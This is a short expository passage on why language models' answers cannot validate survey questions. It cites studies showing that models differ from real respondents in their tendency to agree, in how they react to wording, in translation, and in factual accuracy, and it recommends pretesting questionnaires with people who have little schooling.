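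A language model's answers cannot show that people will understand a survey's questions. *Probable but Not Valid* cites a study in which language models did not share people's tendency to agree with survey statements, and changed their answers in response to wording changes that made no difference to people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that a model trained mainly on English may distort a Lithuanian survey both when translating the questions and when answering them.

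Models also answer factual questions more accurately than the people they simulate. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, simulated respondents with only demographic profiles answered nearly every question about basic finance correctly and seldom said "don't know", unlike the real respondents. A simulated school leaver would probably pass a comprehension test on equalised odds that most real school leavers fail. Before a bank sends out its questionnaire, it should still ask a few people with little schooling to read the questions and explain them in their own words.
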